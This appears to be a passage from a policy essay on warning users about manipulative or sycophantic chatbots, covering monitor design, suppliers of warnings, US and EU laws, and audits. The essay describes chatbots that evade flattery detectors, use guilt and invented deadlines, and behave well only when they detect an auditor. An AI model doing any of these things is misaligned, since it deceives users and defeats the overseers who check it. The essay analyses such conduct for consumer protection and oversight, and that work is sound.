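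A model can also evade a detector without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a chatbot until a flattery detector stops raising alerts, the chatbot may keep whatever flattery the detector can't recognise. Ye and colleagues describe a similar gap between tests. OpenAI reported changes to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, but it still scored as substantially sycophantic on a benchmark of open-ended advice. Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic of the models tested on that benchmark, but as the most sycophantic on another that measures whether models give in when users dispute facts.

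However, manipulation works less well when it has to evade detection. Shoppers chose fewer sponsored books from Salvi and colleagues' chatbot when it had to hide its intent. A detector could therefore protect the café investor without ever showing her an alert, if it made the lender's chatbot stop using guilt and false deadlines. It would help her less against a calm reply that leaves out the risks of the loan.

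## Who should build and control the warnings?

The lender knows what he told his chatbot to do but has little reason to tell the café investor, and the people with the most reason to tell her can't see his instructions. Any plan for supplying warnings has to deal with this problem.

### Four possible suppliers

The developer trains the model, and the deployer adds its own instructions and offers the model to customers, as the lender does. An independent tool maker reads the chat from outside, and the state can order companies to publish a notice. One company may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

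| Supplier | What it can see | Motive to warn | Privacy | How it could slant the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, and chats on its servers | Weak, since users like flattery | Often holds the chats already | Go easy on its own model |
| Deployer | Its instructions, sponsors and sales | Weak, since warnings may cost sales | Usually holds the chats already | Describe its purpose vaguely |
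| Independent tool maker | The text on the screen | Strong if users pay, doubtful if companies do | Has to read every chat | Go easy on companies that pay it |
| State | Whatever it can compel companies to reveal | Depends on politics | Can set rules without reading chats | Single out chatbots that contradict it |

A developer can best measure how often its model flatters, because it can run thousands of test conversations. But people in the quarrel experiments were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot, and the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made users slightly less willing to return. A developer that warned its users would risk losing some to a rival that didn't.

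Deployers face a similar penalty for being honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a political chatbot's purpose turned people against the campaign behind it.

The state can remove that penalty by requiring every competitor to publish the same notice. It can also dictate the design. California's AB 56 requires social media platforms to show users under 18 a "black box warning" like those on tobacco, and sets its format and frequency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025). A fixed format stops companies from hiding the warning in small print, but users may start to ignore it sooner because it never changes.

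State control also carries a political risk. A government could require a warning of political bias on any chatbot that contradicted it. A warning of this kind weakened ChatGPT's case for the economists' consensus. American courts offer some protection, because they are more lenient towards compulsory notices that are factual and uncontroversial. A notice that the user is talking to an AI easily qualifies, but a warning that a reply is flattering them may not.

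The suppliers would also tend to make different mistakes. A company that tags its own replies loses business with every false alarm but little from a missed warning, so it will probably tag too few. An outside tool looks useless if it tags nothing, so its maker may be tempted to tag too many. In both cases the user suffers most of the harm, and she may never find out that a warning was wrong or missing.

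### A monitor on the user's own device

Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept their watchdog separate from the chatbot so that it would not share the chatbot company's incentives. They have in mind a browser extension that would read the latest exchange from the web page, pass it to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on the user's own computer, and show an alert without changing the chatbot's reply.

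The researchers have not yet built this extension. In their experiment, the watchdog ran on their web page and sent each exchange to a model on a server. That model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Even at half a byte each, they would need about 35 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. An extension that runs on a laptop would need a smaller model, and the researchers would have to measure its false alarms again.

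Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider it essential to run the monitor locally. They cite a survey in which 82% of people rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above emails and social media posts. If a monitor sent every exchange to another company, two companies would hold those conversations instead of one.

Whoever runs the monitor could also learn which users are easiest to steer. In the watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's manipulative suggestions (r = 0.22) and reported less manipulation afterwards (r = −0.33). Both correlations are modest, and the researchers measured trust after the chat, which could have changed it. But a company with millions of conversations could identify susceptible users much more accurately, and advertisers would pay for that information.

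A monitor also adds a second layer of persuasion to the chatbot's own, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues put it. Suppose a hotel chain paid the tool's maker to show warnings only when a chatbot praised the chain's rivals. Users would probably choose the chain's hotels more often and still think the tool was protecting them.

Ad blocking offers a precedent. Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, let through ads that met its standards for being unobtrusive and charged large advertisers for the service. The standards may have improved advertising, but the fees meant that a tool people installed to block ads made its money from advertisers.

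For this reason, Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot. An auditor could check the monitor for slant without deciding whether any alert was correct. They could take 100 replies that praise a hotel, swap the hotel's name for a competitor's, and run both sets through the monitor. If it flagged 30 replies with one name and 10 with the other, the name must be affecting the result.

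### Forethought's proposal to highlight rhetoric

*Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a broader tool. It would mark misleading rhetoric, including emotionally loaded language, selective quotation, buried assumptions and citations that don't support the claim, wherever people read or write. Minor problems would get a subtle underline, and different kinds of manipulation would get different colours. Readers could hover over a mark for a one-line explanation, click for the evidence, or hide a whole category.

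The software would split a text into its stated and implied claims, then fetch the works it cites and other background. Classifiers would look for each kind of problem, and a final step would choose which ones are serious and clear enough to show. If the lender's chatbot wrote that "studies show friends make the safest investments", the tool could look for the studies and report that it had found none. That is more useful to the café investor than an "appeal to authority" tag, because it does the checking for her.

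Checking text this thoroughly costs money. Forethought imagines someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page. If the software called a language model five times per sentence and used 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each time, an hour's reading would take 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Forethought concludes that always-on highlighting would be too expensive for most people but worthwhile for texts that are important or widely read.

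A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so the tokens used to check it benefit only that person. On the same assumptions, checking 50 replies a day, each ten sentences long, would take 2.5 million tokens. The watchdog avoids most of this token use by classifying each reply once, but it doesn't check sources.

Forethought expects adoption to be harder than building the technology. Its tools do the most good when many people use them, yet most people "won't care enough to proactively seek them out". Extensions have an extra disadvantage because people must learn about them, trust them and install them before encountering the manipulation. People who do so are likely to be wary already.

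Forethought suggests building such tools into platforms and browsers, or selling a kind of "epistemic guardian angel" the way companies sell antivirus software. Building the tool into a platform would solve the problem of getting it to users. But if the platform is the chatbot itself, control goes back to a company that profits when users keep talking.

The proposal also describes risks for a related tool, which would rate public figures and organisations on how reliable their past statements were. Unreliable sources would have reason to attack the ratings or launch rival tools, and might sue. In response, Forethought proposes a transparent method that outsiders can audit. The developers of a highlighter that publicly labelled a named lender's text as manipulative could expect the same trouble, and three volunteers running a free extension could not afford a long court case.

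If enough people used such tools, companies might change what they write. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from this deterrence rather than from readers noticing the marks. Its highlighter would also have a mode that warns writers about misleading sentences before anyone else reads them. An honest deployer could run the same check on its chatbot's replies before sending them.

### Terms of service, closed apps and voice

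An independent tool also needs access to the conversation. A browser extension can read a chat on a desktop computer, but it can't read the same chat in the chatbot's phone app because phone operating systems stop apps from reading each other's content. Some phones let accessibility software read the whole screen, but a user who gave a warning tool that permission would expose other private information, such as her bank balance, along with her chats.

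Voice conversations are even harder, because the tool would have to listen to both sides and would have no sentence on the screen to highlight. It could sound a tone, but a tone can't show which of the last three sentences was the problem, and a spoken explanation would talk over the chatbot.

Companies can also object through their terms of service. OpenAI's terms have prohibited automatically extracting output from its products. It isn't clear whether that would cover an extension that reads a user's chat on her own computer, but the uncertainty alone could deter a small developer.

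In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension, Ad Observer, collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy in line with a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, corrected this claim in a letter to Facebook, writing that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research, but Facebook had already cut off the researchers.

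Ad blockers have done better in court. The publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the ad blocker did not break competition law. A separate claim, that ad blockers infringe copyright by altering a website's code, was still unresolved in 2025, when the same court sent it back to a lower court. That claim matters for annotation tools because they also alter how a page appears.

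Winning in court doesn't guarantee access, because the browser's maker decides what extensions can do. Google's newer rules for Chrome extensions restrict how ad blockers filter web traffic. An extension that only reads and tags text could work within those rules. But Google also makes Gemini, so it would set the rules for any Chrome extension that monitored its own chatbot. A law could settle this by giving users the right to let software of their choice read their chats.

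### What the law makes companies tell users

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It doesn't prescribe a design for this notice or require a chatbot to reveal a sponsor or purpose.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend the approach of the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising as a model for rules on AI chatbots, which the regulation does not govern. As they explain, it requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. An advertiser that used personal data to choose its audience must also explain the main criteria.

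US states have acted first. By July 2026, 12 of them had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires operators to display a clear notice that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, operators must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, then remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors. People can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

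New York has required companion chatbots to give regular notices since 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. A second law, S9051-B, bans certain chatbot behaviour towards minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What users must be told | Evidence that the notice works |
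|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies to chatbots | That they are dealing with an AI, unless obvious | AI labels did not reduce persuasion or the influence of flattery |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Applies to political advertising | That it is political advertising, and who sponsors it | Labels help people recognise advertising if they notice them |
| California SB 243 | In force | That the chatbot is not human; for known minors, also regular reminders and breaks | As for Article 50; reminders untested in the chatbot trials |
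| New York's companion law (2025) | In force | That the companion is not human, repeatedly | As for SB 243 |
| New York S9051-B | Signed, not yet in force | Nothing | None needed, as it bans behaviour instead |

The poor results for AI labels should be read cautiously because nearly everyone in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Article 50 and SB 243 waive the notice in much the same situation, so the experiment tested it where it is least necessary under those laws. Someone who had mistaken a chatbot for a person might react strongly to learning the truth. People also have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their opinions.

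Still, the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that such a notice is poor protection against persuasion even when it tells readers something new.

None of the five laws requires a deployer to publish its chatbot's purpose or instructions, which is the disclosure that halved persuasion. General advertising law in Europe and the United States does require companies to identify paid promotion, but they can usually comply with something like the "Sponsored" labels that made little measurable difference to the people choosing books.

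### New York's ban on flattering minors

Ibrahim and colleagues cite New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) as one of the proposals behind the interest in warning labels, but the law regulates companion features instead. It lists 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features", including claims to be human, encouragement to keep secrets from adults, and replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The attorney general can sue, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

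New York's law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Disagreement among the 106 experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues suggests that judges will also find this difficult. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from telling a 12-year-old that she did well on hard homework. The attorney general can issue more detailed rules, which could distinguish deserved praise from flattery.

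Although the law focuses on children, it also affects adults, and it covers almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, not only those sold as companions. A company may offer the listed features to a New York user only if it has checked her age by an approved method and does not know her to be a minor, so an adult who declined the check would also get a chatbot without those features, which include flattery. The Business Council of New York State complained in a May memo that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That overstates the final text, which bans features rather than access, although a company might find it cheaper to exclude minors than to comply.

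The law also has a gap where hidden purposes matter most, because it exempts chatbots that can only provide customer service or information about a company's products. A lender's chatbot that could discuss only loans might therefore be free to use flattery to make a 17-year-old want one.

California took another approach in September 2026. Levy reports that its new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The law is harder to state than New York's rule but leaves more room to define good behaviour in detail. Neither has been in use long enough to compare the results.

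### Warn the user or change the model?

New York's ban reflects a broader objection that warnings make users responsible for a fault in the product. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to improve the models themselves. They suggest that a chatbot could include several perspectives in its replies, or ask questions that help users think through their situation before it validates them. If a user described a quarrel with a sister, for example, the chatbot might begin by asking what the sister would say happened.

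A company that can label its own reply as manipulative could also withhold it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* raises this possibility, since software that can read a chatbot's plan for a reply, as the DISARM interface did, could also block the reply. The paper also proposes that when a user asks for balance or refuses, the system should drop its hidden goal or transfer her to a chatbot without one.

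Warnings may even keep people in a conversation they ought to leave. The same paper describes a "protective honeypot", an interface that points out manipulation and so makes continuing seem safe. The paper recommends clear ways to leave, such as a new conversation, a different chatbot or a source that isn't an AI. The experiment could not show whether people would have used them, because everyone had to exchange at least seven messages.

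Companies have commercial reasons to prefer a warning banner to a better model. A banner leaves in place the flattery that users like, and the company can point to it if someone complains. In a 2025 Georgetown Law policy brief, Levine and two other former federal officials list much stronger measures, including separating safety decisions from revenue decisions and recalling a chatbot if its maker can't stop dangerous flattery. They doubt that companies will adopt these measures unprompted, because many conflict with how the companies make money.

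The case for warnings is that people are already using models that flatter or persuade them. In Naveed and Fain's tests, telling a model to put accuracy first only partly stopped it from agreeing with its users. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and remove the restraint its developer trained into it. A law or a promise from OpenAI won't protect someone using that model, but a monitor on her own device might.

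Better training also doesn't stop a deployer from using a model to persuade people. The lender could take a model that never flatters by default and instruct it to sell loans. Some of this persuasion would be legitimate, since businesses may promote their products and campaigns may argue their case. Banning such persuasion would go too far, but customers can reasonably expect to know about it.

These arguments concern different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a developer finds in testing that its model flatters people about their quarrels, changing the model is a better remedy than adding a banner, since the banners had at most a modest effect on influence. A deployer with a lawful purpose should disclose it. Live annotations make the most sense when they come from outsiders, who can see a bad reply but cannot change it.

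### Disclosure by deployers, audits by outsiders

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure of purpose may mislead because the deployer chooses what to report. They argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The lender would then have to tell the café investor that he pays for the chatbot and wants her to borrow, and an outside auditor would check that this was true and complete.

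If he objects that his full instructions are a trade secret, he could give them to the auditor and show customers only a short statement of purpose. That could be enough, since general warnings worked nearly as well as the full instructions in political chats. But nobody has compared the two in the same experiment, or tested a short statement on people choosing a loan.

The auditor would first compare the disclosure with the instructions that reach the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could confirm what those instructions are, so the lender couldn't give the auditor a harmless set and use another.

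She would also need to test how the chatbot behaves, since innocent-looking instructions can lead it to guilt-trip customers and invent deadlines. She could do this by posing as a customer, without reading anyone's private chats. If the chatbot invented a deadline in 2% of conversations, 150 test conversations would give her a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Unlike a live detector, she could spend an hour on a doubtful reply, and her false alarms would not discourage customers from taking good advice.

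A dishonest lender might program its chatbot to behave well with anyone who seemed to be an auditor, just as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. Test customers would therefore have to look ordinary, and the auditor might still need a sample of real conversations from users who agreed to share them.

An auditor whom the lender pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The Georgetown brief recommends that government agencies conduct the audits, or at least be able to review them. In September 2026, California adopted two laws that set standards for independent auditors of AI tools, DanvilleSanRamon reports. Publishing the audit's method and test conversations would let others check it for political or commercial slant.

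The brief proposes that if an audit finds manipulation, the company should notify each exposed user and give specific examples. It calls this a "Flo notice", after the period-tracking app Flo, which had to tell its users that it had shared their health data. Such a notice would come late, and in the DISARM experiment a late explanation seemed to help less than tags during the chat. But the notice could still reach the café investor before she signed for a second loan.

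When a model's flattery is habitual rather than sponsored, its developer could publish how often it occurs in different kinds of conversation, as Anthropic has done for Claude, and let auditors repeat the measurement. Few users would read the figures, but regulators could use them to set a limit, and deployers could use them to choose a model.
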